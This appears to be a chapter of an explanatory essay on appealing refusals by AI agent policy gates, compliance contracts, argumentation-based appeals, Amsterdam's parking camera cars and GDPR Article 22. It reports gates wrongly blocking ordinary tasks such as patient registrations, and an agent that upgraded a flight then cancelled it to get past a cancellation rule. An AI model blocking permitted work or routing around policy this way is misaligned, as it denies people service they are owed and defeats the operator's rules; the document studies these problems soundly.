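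LeanGuard's designers say that two of its rules were stricter than the source policy. Those two rules alone stopped 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard blocked on τ²-bench. These refusals are the best evidence in either study of blocks that the policy's writers might not have wanted, but they were not necessarily all wrongful. The rule responsible for most of them limits changes to a retail order, and the written policy, as quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, also says that an agent may call the exchange or modification tools only once per order. Whether a particular refusal was wrongful depends on how one reads that sentence.

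The largest drop in success was on a different benchmark, DTap, which includes ordinary tasks in fields such as medicine, travel and finance. When Sankar and colleagues let the agent read records but not change them, success on these tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where the tasks rarely require changing records, success barely moved, from 75.1% to 75.3%.

The researchers traced 1,918 cases that the agent solved without LeanGuard but failed with it. The first obstacle was a refusal to register a patient in 992 of them, and a refusal to make some other unauthorised change in another 810. A hospital manager would presumably have allowed many of those registrations, but the gate was applying its settings correctly. The figures therefore show the effect of withholding permissions and reveal little about errors in the logic, and they show that a perfectly verified gate can still be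 almost useless to the people it serves.

### Finding a nearby request that would pass

When LeanGuard denies an action, it can return the decision record with a plain-language hint, such as an instruction to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. The proofs don't cover the hint. Returning the record and hint increased the share of denied actions that agents later completed, after meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% with a bare denial to 9.1%.

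Sankar and colleagues also built a tool that looks for a corrected request and proves that the policy would allow it. Given a denied call with arguments x, the tool searches a finite set C of alternatives for some x′ such that

EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(x′) = allow.

EditOK defines which changes preserve the customer's intention, and D is LeanGuard's decision. In one example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70 more. If the task allows a smaller amount, the tool can suggest 40. It tries up to 32 alternatives in order of preference and returns the first one for which it finds a proof.

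The researchers applied the tool to the 1,613 policy denials in their logs. In 252 of them, the problem was the argument values, and the tool found a proved repair for 88, usually within a few milliseconds. Of these, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method, and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. A customer could act on either kind of repair at once if told, for example, "We can't refund this to a different card, but we can refund it to the one you paid with."

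Many of the remaining denials needed no search, because stating what was missing would have been enough. In 298 cases the agent had skipped an earlier step, such as identifying the customer, and in 185 it lacked the customer's approval.

The repair tool has been tested only offline, without giving its suggestions to any agent. When an agent made the repaired call on its own, the task succeeded in 16 of 22 cases, compared with 7 of the other 66, but agents that find the right correction may just be better at the task. When the tool finds no repair, an acceptable alternative may still exist outside the set it tried.

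The tool would find nothing useful for the bereaved passenger, because her request identifies only the reservation, and changing that would cancel a different trip. None of the 252 denials caused by argument values came from the airline's cancellation rule.

It may still be possible to cancel in two steps. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which an agent upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, since business passengers can always cancel. It calls this an unintended workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the agent full credit. The clauses quoted in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* allow a change of cabin on any reservation and contain no exception for recent upgrades. FORGE's compensation rule closes a similar loophole by checking the cabin before any change, but the published description of its cancellation rule doesn't mention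 such a check.

If the airline accepts this route, the passenger should be told about it and the price of the upgrade. If it doesn't, the formal rule is too permissive and needs correcting. A system that automatically searched for longer sequences of actions would soon force the airline to decide whether to accept such routes.

### Reasons that stop at the agent

Both FORGE and LeanGuard send their reasons for a refusal to the AI agent. The passenger learns only what the agent tells her, and in the airline tests neither checker verified that explanation. LeanGuard's record might show that her reason for cancelling did not meet the insurance condition, while the agent tells her that economy tickets are never refundable. She would then not know that a doctor's letter could matter.

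An airline could fix this fairly easily, because the software already produces most of the content. It could send the customer a readable copy of the record, with other people's personal data removed and an address for appeals added. That would be sensible whatever reasons the law requires the airline to give.

A harder problem is that many refusals never reach the gate. In the FORGE tests, the agents also had the written policy in their instructions, so they could refuse a customer without proposing a cancellation. The published figures give a rough minimum for how often this happened. The 24 tasks that call for a refusal make up 288 of the 600 airline trials. FORGE issued a denial in at most 68 of those, and at most 111 failed, since 81.5% of all airline trials succeeded. So in at least 109 trials, the agent correctly withheld what the customer wanted and FORGE blocked nothing.

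Those refusals were correct by the benchmark's standard, but an agent that misreads the policy could wrongly refuse someone in the same way. The gate would have no denied call to record, and its proofs would not apply to the decision. To give such a passenger something to appeal, the airline would have to log the agent's own refusals too, or require the agent to submit every cancellation request to the gate before refusing it.

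## Treating a complaint as a request to check compliance: the Lufthansa pricing example

FORGE and LeanGuard check an action before it runs, so they miss any refusal that an agent issues without proposing an action. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking decisions afterwards. If someone complains about a decision, an examiner tests it against a formal specification. In principle, this covers any decision, including the refusals that FORGE and LeanGuard miss.

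The researchers call the specification a compliance contract. It states unambiguously the constraints that each part of the system must meet, including legal and consumer-protection requirements. A complaint is then a request to check whether the system kept to the contract in that case. An explanation alone would not settle this, because it describes how the system reached a decision, and someone would still have to work out whether the decision broke a rule. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) similarly finds that common explanation methods give people limited insight into whether a decision is correct.

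### Turning competition law into two norms

The paper's example is a real dispute over Lufthansa's fares. Air Berlin collapsed in October 2017 and left Lufthansa with a monopoly on some German domestic routes for a few months, according to the Oman Observer's *No antitrust probe for Lufthansa over rising ticket prices* (2018). Fares rose, and passengers complained to the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority. At first, Lufthansa replied that its pricing algorithm had acted autonomously. The Local's *Watchdog accuses Lufthansa of price hikes in wake of Air Berlin bankruptcy* (2017) quotes the authority's response: "Companies can't hide behind algorithms." The authority analysed 412 flights on 13 routes over 44 days and decided not to open formal proceedings, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lufthansa Cleared in Airfare Price Increase Investigation* (2018).

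An airline that wanted a compliance contract for its fares would begin with elicitation. In this step, developers and lawyers list the applicable laws and standards, including competition, consumer-protection and non-discrimination law. They would also need to know how airlines price seats. Similar seats are divided into tiers, each with a higher preset price range than the last, and a more expensive tier goes on sale when the cheaper one has sold out. According to Aler Tubella and colleagues, an airline may not exploit a competitor's bankruptcy by raising prices sharply or selling only the most expensive tiers.

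The next stage, interpretation, turns vague phrases such as "comparable to previous years' prices" into something a computer can calculate. The paper suggests two concrete rules, or norms:

- The airline must sell every seat in the cheaper tiers before it offers the dearer ones.
- Prices in a tier must stay within 30% of that tier's average over the previous five years, comparing the same route and the same day.

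Formalisation then expresses the norms in a rule language and links their terms to events the system can observe. The paper does not write out the formulas, but they might look like this for tiers numbered from the cheapest upwards:

OnSale(k) → SoldOut(j), for every tier j < k

|p − m| ≤ 0.3m

Here p is any price charged in a tier and m is the five-year average for that tier.

Finally, during the negotiation and validation stage, managers, developers, testers and lawyers discuss whether the norms interpret the law accurately. Users and regulators should join them where possible. The regulator's approval matters most, because once the regulator has accepted the norms, the airline can answer a complaint of illegality by showing that it followed them.

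### How well the norms fit the case

Suppose the three tiers on a route cost €80, €120 and €200, as they did in earlier years. The airline puts two seats in the cheapest tier and two in the next, and all four sell within minutes. Everyone else pays €200. The airline has complied with both norms, because neither specifies how many seats a tier must contain, but it has done almost exactly what the first norm was meant to prevent.

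The second norm also has problems. It applies to prices more than 30% below the average as well as above it, so an airline that halved a fare would break the contract. The "same day" in an earlier year could mean the same date or the same weekday, and the choice would affect the result. Lufthansa board member Harry Hohmeister told Reuters, in a report carried by Business Recorder, that the steepest rises came at peak times such as Monday mornings and Friday afternoons.

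Hohmeister also disputed the authority's figures. The authority had found that fares on domestic routes rose by an average of 25% to 30%. Lufthansa calculated an average rise of only 3% after adjusting for other economic effects, though about 5% of customers paid 25% to 30% more. Both sides must agree on what to measure before a 30% bound can settle a complaint.

The norms also probably do not capture the authority's reasoning. Aler Tubella and colleagues write that Lufthansa cleared itself by showing that the cheaper tiers had sold out and that each tier's price range was comparable to previous years'. The first point resembles a defence Lufthansa gave in December 2017, that flights were filling faster and leaving only expensive booking classes for late buyers. Germany's account in the OECD's *Annual Report on Competition Policy Developments in Germany* (2019) gives different reasons. Strict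 merger control had let easyJet enter the market quickly, and prices then fell again at once. The loss of Air Berlin's capacity would have raised prices even with healthy competition.

Those reasons concern the whole market, which a pricing algorithm neither controls nor fully observes. Aler Tubella and colleagues offer the norms only as a simple illustration. They expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and depend little on the outside world, which would make the abuse of a monopoly a hard case.

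### What the examiner needs

To check a past decision, the examiner needs the inputs the system received and the relevant state of the world at the time. For a fare, that means knowing when each tier sold out, when its seats went on sale and every price the airline set for it. The second norm also requires five years of earlier prices. If the algorithm learns from new data, the examiner must test the version that made the decision, since the current one may behave differently.

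These requirements go beyond a denial record, because they include facts the gate never used. They may also conflict with data protection. If the history is incomplete, the examiner can rerun the decision under monitoring, which may still reveal some violations.

### Why check only when someone complains

The same contract could be used to check every decision, or to prevent the system from breaking a norm at all. Aler Tubella and colleagues call this regimentation and object mainly to the extra work it requires. Before each action, the system would have to work out whether a norm applied and how to follow it, and might need to fetch outside information. They suggest that an organisation might reserve such checks for critical decisions. For the rest, it could be cheaper to examine only contested decisions and accept the sanctions for any violations found.

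This saves the operator money, but it leaves passengers to find the violations. A passenger who sees a €200 price cannot tell whether a cheaper tier was still available, so she may have no reason to complain. Sanctions are also a poor substitute for prevention when harm is irreversible, as it may be with medical treatment.

The argument that checking every action takes too much work has become weaker for simple rules. LeanGuard and the AWS gate already evaluate every call, and comparing a fare with a stored average would add little work. The argument is still persuasive where a check needs a difficult proof or data from outside the organisation. A gate can also apply the rules to every action while an examiner handling complaints investigates the facts that the gate used without checking.

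### When the system has complied

In a proof-gated system, a compliance check will usually find that the system complied, because the gate blocks any action that does not comply. A complaint can still expose a factual error or a fault in the software around the gate. The customer whose order date the agent misread could win if the examiner checked the date against an independent record. But if the complaint is about a parcel that arrived late, the customer would learn only that the gate had applied the 90-day rule correctly, which they had not disputed.

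The contract defines a correct decision, so checking a decision against it does not address a complaint that the contract itself is wrong. In the 2020 proposal, the time to raise that objection is during validation, before the system has refused anyone, and the people it later refuses may not take part at that stage.

Both Lufthansa norms restrict what the airline may do, so an airline that sold no tickets would satisfy them. A compliance check can help a person who has been refused only if the contract also contains duties, such as paying every refund that meets certain conditions.

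Three of the 2020 authors returned to the problem in Dignum, Michael and colleagues' *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025), which treats an appeal as a dialogue between the affected person and a representative of the institution. The person may allege factual errors or unfairness, but may also say, "You operationalised the norm incorrectly." The two sides take turns answering each other with stronger arguments, and whoever runs out loses. This lets the person challenge the specification, but someone still has to decide which argument is stronger.

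### Giving arguments a numerical strength

Computational argumentation is one way to make that decision. It represents a dispute as a graph of arguments and calculates which conclusions survive. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that refuses anyone with a career break. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the result or to the reasoning behind it, while a regulator could object to the rule as it applies to everyone. If the objection succeeded, the lender might add an exception for parental leave.

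In the version used here, each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which measures how convincing it is on its own. One argument may attack another, giving a reason against it, or support it. An argument's final strength takes its attackers and supporters into account. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, calculate it with a method called DF-QuAD, which first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of all the attackers:

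a = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

It combines the supporters in the same way to get s. With no attackers, a is 0, and with no supporters, s is 0. For an argument with base score b, the final strength is then

b − b(a − s) if a ≥ s, or b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s > a.

### One appeal, worked through

Suppose a passenger who paid €200 asks for a refund of €120, the difference between that fare and the cheapest tier. The airline's gate allows such refunds only when a fare broke one of the two norms, so it refuses. On appeal, the passenger points out that the fare was far higher than a year earlier. The airline replies that it satisfied both norms. The passenger then argues that the norms let an airline put almost no seats in the cheap tiers. The scores below are invented for illustration.

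| Argument | Role | Base score | Strength before the new argument | Strength after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airline should refund €120 | Claim | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| The fare satisfied both norms, so no refund is due | Attacks the claim | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| The fare was far higher than a year earlier | Supports the claim | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The norms allow almost no cheap seats | Attacks the airline's argument | 0.9 | n/a | 0.90 |

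Before the new argument, the attack on the claim exceeds the support by 0.4, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30. Freedman and colleagues accept a claim when its strength is above 0.5, so the appeal fails. The new argument reduces the strength of the airline's argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. The support now exceeds the attack by 0.32, which raises the claim's strength to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, and the appeal succeeds.

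The fare still satisfies both norms, but that is no longer enough reason to refuse the refund. This gives the complaint a hearing, which the compliance check could not do.

However, the result depends heavily on the scores. With the other numbers unchanged, the passenger wins only if her new argument scores above 0.5, so whoever assigns that score effectively decides the appeal. Two weak objections can also win together, because two scores of 0.3 combine to 0.51. An appellant could therefore succeed by submitting one weak point twice in different words, unless someone removed the duplicate.

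In Freedman and colleagues' system, a language model assigns the scores. The researchers proved that, under DF-QuAD, adding an argument on the claim's side can never reduce the claim's strength. This protects appellants from being penalised for making a relevant point, but the scores may still be unfair. Dignum and colleagues also allow disputes about the relative strength of arguments, which is fairer but could make appeals much longer.

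### What researchers have tested

Freedman and colleagues tested their method on three sets of 500 true-or-false claims. It was about as accurate as ordinary prompting. For example, with GPT-4o on medical claims, the best argument-based version scored 83%, against 85% for simply asking the model. In a separate example, reducing one faulty argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 corrected a wrong verdict. The experiments measured how well the system judged claims, and the researchers left human evaluation for later.

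Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, came closer to testing a correction that outlasts one case. Their system, ArgEval, uses clinical guidelines to build a general graph of arguments for each of nine treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. For each patient, it then removes the arguments that don't apply. A change to the general graph therefore affects later patients too. The researchers call this global contestability, as opposed to local contestability, which changes only the case in dispute.

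After examining one patient's results, the researchers adjusted the scores for one radiotherapy dose and clarified two descriptions the system used to judge whether surgery was suitable. Across 3,240 combinations of patient and treatment, the share of recommendations that matched the expected labels rose from 80% to 88%. This is good evidence that one correction can help in other cases. But the researchers made the changes themselves, knew the expected answers and deliberately chose a version of ArgEval with room to improve. They left open whether patients or doctors could find the same corrections.

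Some researchers work backward from the desired verdict. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) calculate how much weight each attack or support would need for an argument to reach a chosen strength. They tested the method on synthetic graphs. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) looks for changes to the initial scores instead. Such calculations could help an appellant choose which point to concentrate on, but they are not evidence that the weights or scores should change. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that people need compelling evidence to demand that a decision be revoked.

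This work is still at an early stage. In August 2026, Yin, Miller and colleagues described argument-based decision support as a long-term research agenda in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*.

### Can the verdict coexist with a proof?

The gate's proof that the specification forbids the refund and the appeal verdict that the specification should have allowed it can both be right. They conflict once the airline acts on the verdict. If it issues the refund without going through the gate, it can no longer say that every action satisfied the specification. If it revises the specification instead, it can still say this, but only under the new rules, and it must redo any proofs that relied on the old ones.

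One way to limit the damage is to separate the rules that an appeal may change from the limits it may not. In the terms of Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, a successful appeal could add an action to the set the gate admits, provided the action stayed within the larger set of safe actions. A €120 refund could easily fit within such a limit. A blocked plan for an electricity grid might fall outside it if the disputed rule is itself the safety limit. In that case, a successful argument should lead to a review of the rule before anyone runs the plan.

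The appeal system could be partly verified. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) describes a design in which a language model proposes arguments and a formal solver works out which are acceptable, recalculating whenever a user changes the argument graph. Engineers could prove that the solver calculates correctly, but not that the passenger's argument deserved a score of 0.9, so the airline would still need someone with the authority to set that score and answer for it.

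## Designing appeals into Amsterdam's camera cars

Someone with the authority to decide an appeal can help only if the passenger can reach them. Design researchers study how to build a route to that person into a system before it refuses anyone. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) studies this in Amsterdam, where cars with cameras enforce the parking rules. The cars rely on image recognition and a human inspector rather than a proof gate. But Amsterdam already has an appeal route, and its officials could explain what tends to happen to the complaints they receive.

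### From a number plate to a fine

Community service officers drive the cars through the city's parking areas. Software reads each number plate and checks a national register for a payment or a permit. If it finds neither, the driver has five minutes from the scan to pay. After that, an inspector from the company that runs the system looks at four photos to see whether the software misread the plate or the car was only unloading or waiting at a traffic light. An inspector who is unsure sends a colleague on a scooter to check. If the inspector finds no misreading or valid reason for the stop, the municipal tax authorities look up the owner and send a fine.

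The owner has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photos, with bystanders and other plates obscured. A separate service will file the objection for free. In the op-ed *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*, Alfrink (2023) credits the city's vocal citizens with some of this progress.

The photos are good evidence in a dispute about facts. They could show that the software confused two plates, or that the driver was carrying boxes to a doorway. They would not help a driver who paid after seven minutes because the payment app had crashed, since that driver objects to the five-minute limit. The photos can also help the city. One official recalled showing a court what a car had captured and getting a favourable ruling.

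### A two-minute film about rubbish

The researchers based their own design on another use of the cars, spotting rubbish on the street, which Amsterdam had tried in a pilot. They used speculative design, in which designers present an invented product in enough detail for people to discuss its consequences. In their film, which lasts just under two minutes, a car photographs rubbish, software maps it, and the city sends out trucks. The film then shows some people feeling watched and avoiding public spaces, the software mistaking other objects for rubbish, and a model trained on old data sending trucks to the wrong places.

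The citizens in the film read an explanation of the system, contact the city and discuss their concern with a representative. Together they decide what to do. The city then labels the cars with their purpose, discards personal data before the cars transmit anything, has a person check the images and regularly updates the model.

Every dispute in the film therefore ends with a change to the system, much as an appeal against a gate might end with a revised specification. The film doesn't show how a conversation with an official leads to new software, which the interviews suggest is the hard part.

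### What officials expected to go wrong

Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed each of them. Ten worked in innovation and research, three in digital strategy, two in legal affairs and two in traffic and parking.

The officials doubted that many citizens would know enough to object. People may not realise that an algorithm contributed to a decision, and some wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded people in the street. Some city staff also wrongly described a score of 0.8, which measured how well a model's outlines overlapped with the correct ones, as "80% accuracy".

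Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service as a result. The rubbish pilot aimed to correct this, and several officials also worried that changing the system in response to individual complaints could bring the imbalance back. Other officials thought such changes reasonable if they benefited most citizens. An operator that corrects its specification only after appeals runs the same risk, because the rules will gradually come to suit people with the time and confidence to appeal.

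A complaint can also get lost within the city's administration. Residents with a parking problem tend to contact their district office, which passes the question to parking enforcement. Enforcement may then have to send someone to look at the street. The system for reporting faults to developers accepted reports from the staff who check the software's output, but not directly from citizens. If an outside supplier provides the service, the city may have to wait for the next tender, typically after three years, to impose new requirements.

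Officials also said that when a new council changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the business rules and software that carry out the old one. Any proof-gated system would keep enforcing the outdated rule in every case until someone updated it.

A formal dispute starts as a complaint, then goes to an internal committee as an objection, then to an ombudsperson and finally to a judge. The process still relies heavily on paper mail, and officials said it can make people feel like offenders. City lawyers phone people who have appealed, look for another solution and offer them the chance to withdraw. This may spare people a stressful case, but a withdrawn appeal produces no ruling, so the underlying fault may remain unless somebody records it.

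Staff time is also short. One official said the people handling freedom of information requests were two years behind. Officials expect these obstacles, but citizens might name others. The researchers interviewed no citizens, and more than half of the officials worked mainly on pilots.

### Five loops from dispute to change

From these accounts, the researchers drew a diagram of five loops through which disputes could change a public AI system. The refund shop could use the same five:

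1. People appeal against individual decisions. A customer corrects the order date.
2. People take part in developing the system. Customers comment on the formal refund rule before the shop adopts it.
3. People take part in making the policy. Customers argue for an exception for anyone in hospital.
4. Staff look at appeals as a group and report patterns to developers. The shop notices ten appeals about late parcels and makes the 90 days run from delivery.
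5. Staff report patterns to policymakers. The shop notices several appeals from hospital patients and changes the policy.

Alfrink and colleagues found that Amsterdam concentrated on the first two. They recommended more attention to the others, especially the monitoring of appeals. Each appellant sees only one refusal, so someone has to compare cases to notice a faulty rule. One official likewise said that ten similar complaints should prompt the city to check whether something was wrong.

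### Contestability by design

The film drew on earlier work arguing that systems need more than an appeal form added at the end. Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, argued that they need "contestability by design" at every stage of their life. Almada found it unclear whether the right to human intervention in European data-protection law covers decisions that software shapes but a person signs. Even where the right applies, Almada argued, people may lack the information to use it, or the human reviewer may introduce new biases.

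Almada, quoted in *Designing for Contestation* (2021), requires at a minimum that "users and third parties" can effectively seek human intervention in a decision. Including third parties matters because an appeal route open only to the requester would exclude people like the household that loses power.

Almada also suggests that a trusted third party's algorithm could review decisions automatically. In a proof-gated system, a second checker could expose a bug in the first. But if both used the same specification, they would wrongly refuse the same actions.

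### The framework, feature by feature

*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, 2022) sets out the framework behind the film. It has five features for use by different parties: the developer, the human controller who supervises the system, the decision subject (the person the decision concerns) and third parties such as advocates or regulators.

The framework's first feature is built-in safeguards, and one of its two examples is formal constraints. A constraint can stop a harmful automated decision before anyone has to complain. But a gate is also a formal constraint, and when it wrongly refuses an action, the safeguard causes the problem. Suppose a clerk at the shop decides that the AI agent misjudged a refund and tells it to pay. The clerk has corrected the agent, as the framework recommends, but the gate will still block the payment if the formal rule forbids it. People therefore need a way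 to contest the safeguard as well as the AI system it constrains.

The table compares the five features with the proof-gated and nearly proof-gated systems in the earlier examples.

| Feature | Who uses it | Nearest counterpart | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to constrain the AI system | The gate and its specification | A way to contest the safeguard |
| Interactive controls | Human controllers and decision subjects | Submitting a proof to the Linux kernel; LeanGuard's search for a permitted request | Controls that an ordinary customer can use |
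| Explanations | Decision subjects | Denial records and failed rules | Delivery to the affected person |
| Intervention requests | Decision subjects and third parties | None | Human review, representation and group complaints |
| Tools for scrutiny | Decision subjects and third parties | Formal proofs; AWS's links from rules to source text | Access for outsiders |

Proof-gated systems do best on tools for scrutiny. The framework's examples of these tools include formal proofs and norms linked to their implementation. The compliance contract in the Lufthansa example also links norms to their implementation. The systems' explanations are precise, but they cover only the refusal. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that people also need to know about choices made during development. For a gate, that would include who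 wrote the formal rule, which text they based it on, and what they left out.

Intervention requests have no real counterpart yet. The closest is the Grey door-access system, whose users could change a policy on the spot to let someone in without anyone reviewing whether the refusal was right.

The framework also lists six development practices. Before building, developers anticipate harms and set acceptance criteria. "Agonistic" development treats conflict as useful and lets stakeholders argue over the design, which for a gate would mean arguing over the specification. Quality assurance takes place both during development and after deployment, when appeals and corrections become feedback. The last two practices are risk mitigation, for example by educating users, and third-party oversight.

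Nobody has shown that this combination works. Alfrink and colleagues acknowledged in their camera-car study that the framework had not been validated. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, added that researchers had evaluated little of the wider design knowledge with practitioners. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (2025) proposes a way to assess how contestable a system is. Any such assessment should report intervention requests separately, because a gate with excellent proofs could still score well overall when there is nobody to appeal to.

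### Four decisions to make before the first appeal

A list of features leaves open who may use them and for what. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed 65 responses to a proposed Australian framework for AI ethics. The responses, from companies, universities, public bodies and others, left an operator with four matters to decide.

The operator must first say what people may contest. The Australian proposal covered an algorithm's use and output, but many respondents wanted to add its design, including its decision rules. For a gate, this scope determines whether a customer may challenge the specification or only the facts. If customers may challenge only the facts, the one whose parcel arrived late cannot challenge the specification, which is the only argument that could win.

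Respondents proposed allowing group actions and representation by advocates, and one regulator wanted people whom an algorithm might affect in future to be able to bring challenges too. Group actions suit specification errors well because the same rule blocks everyone in the same position. They would also spare individuals some of the work. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and concluded that contesting a decision requires cooperation between the person affected, officials and third parties.

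Someone must also be accountable for the result. Several respondents would choose whoever has the power to fix the problem. At the shop, who that is depends on the grounds for the challenge, so the customer needs a single place to complain that can pass the complaint to the right person. Amsterdam's officials favoured a similar arrangement, with one central phone line and complaints sorted behind the scenes.

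Finally, the operator must choose a reviewer. An internal reviewer can usually reverse a decision fastest, while a court or ombudsman is more independent but may be slow or expensive. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) reports that people consider an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. Rerunning the same gate on the same facts would be an extreme case, because the answer could not change.

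### Do appeal routes make decisions seem fairer?

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested this with 267 people. Each read about Kim, a fictional person whose loan application a bank had rejected. The researchers varied whether the bank explained the rejection, whether a person had overseen the algorithm, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. Participants rated the process from −3 to 3.

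Offering an appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, accounting for about 14% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. Explanations made the information seem fairer, but the study found no evidence that they made the appeal more valuable. Human oversight of the original decision had no detectable effect on ratings of procedural fairness.

The individual ratings are less encouraging. Most of the gain came from a question about whether the decision could be corrected, which is close to asking whether an appeal exists. Participants still thought that Kim had little voice in the process and little influence over the outcome:

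| Average rating | No appeal | Appeal against the decision | Appeal against the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Other evidence is mixed. Yurrita and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs improved perceived fairness. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), a later study of 223 people by Yurrita, Verma and others, suggests that the choice of reviewer matters. The decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought the decision-maker was, which in turn affected how fair the process seemed. An operator might therefore gain more from appointing a visibly competent reviewer than from promising human oversight in general terms.

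All these results concern perceptions. Kim's appeal never took place, so participants could not know whether it would have corrected anything. An operator could improve its ratings with an appeal button that never led to a reversal, and a fair-looking process might discourage people from pursuing a justified complaint. To find out whether appeals work, researchers would need to measure how many wrongful refusals are reversed on appeal and how often the gate repeats the same mistakes.

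### The objection that features are not power

A city could install every feature in the framework and still ignore its citizens. One official said that the film assumed a very assertive citizen and a city representative with the time to listen and the commitment to act. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme shows what can happen when a government doesn't act on what appeals reveal. For four years, the government automatically raised debts against welfare recipients and pressed them to prove that they owed nothing. As Lyons and colleagues recount, people could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts because of faults in the system. The government kept using the system until a class action led it to concede that the scheme was unlawful.

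In that case the appeals helped some individuals while the rule stayed in place for everyone else. Appeals can even protect a bad rule. Lyons and colleagues cite a report in which the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, found that governments had pointed to their appeals processes as a reason to resist oversight and reform.

The designers accept much of this objection. Alfrink and colleagues conclude that contestable public AI "demands interventions in how executive power uses technology to enact policy", beyond giving citizens more influence over algorithms and data. They want elected councillors to scrutinise the use of AI and policymakers to monitor appeals. Alfrink (2024) goes further in the propositions accompanying the doctoral thesis *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, stating that governments cannot be trusted around AI and that distrust of AI is productive. On this view,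 citizens keep granting or withholding legitimacy, so no design can secure it in advance.

This is a good reply for a city, where residents can vote out a council that ignores them, although surveys show that few people in Amsterdam believe they have real influence. It is weaker for a private company. The shop's customers don't elect its managers, and the shop can close its complaints desk at any time. Customers who can't take their business elsewhere need a law or an outside body that can make the shop reconsider.

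## The right to human intervention and the drivers Uber deactivated

European Union law gives some customers and workers this kind of outside help. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, and requires a way to contest those it permits. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. Uber's software was not proof-gated, but the case shows what a regulator expects when software cuts someone off without prior human review.

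### What counts as an automated decision

Article 22, headed *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), set out three conditions for applying it. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

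SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman known as OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA about this information, it disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had not made a decision itself, because the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

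The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that calculating a score is itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that otherwise the agency would not have to give people information about the logic behind their score, and the lender, who might have to, generally would not have that information.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that runs a gate for several airlines and tells each one only "allow" or "deny". If the airlines almost always follow its verdicts, the company could not escape Article 22 by calling them advice. But if a supplier merely processes data on an airline's instructions, responsibility would normally stay with the airline.

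The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a body of European privacy regulators, says in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that a decision is still "solely" automated if a person routinely applies the computer's output without influencing the result. The guidelines require oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

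Cancelling someone's contract or denying them housing benefit affects their legal rights. According to the guidelines, decisions about credit, jobs, university admission and access to health services can have similarly significant effects. A speeding fine issued purely on a camera's evidence is an automated decision, so software as simple as a gate that compares a date with a limit can make one too.

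### The exceptions and their safeguards

Article 22 is phrased as a right, but the CJEU treats it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone complains. An organisation may make a solely automated decision of this kind only if one of three exceptions applies:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
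- The person has given explicit consent.

Necessity is a demanding test. According to the Article 29 Data Protection Working Party, a decision is not necessary if the organisation could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means. But a large volume of cases can make routine human involvement impractical. An employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post, for example, may need software to draw up a shortlist.

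When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the article's wording leaves the safeguards to that law, but the CJEU held that they must include at least the same three rights.

An automated decision may use health data and other sensitive categories of data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and in either case only with suitable safeguards.

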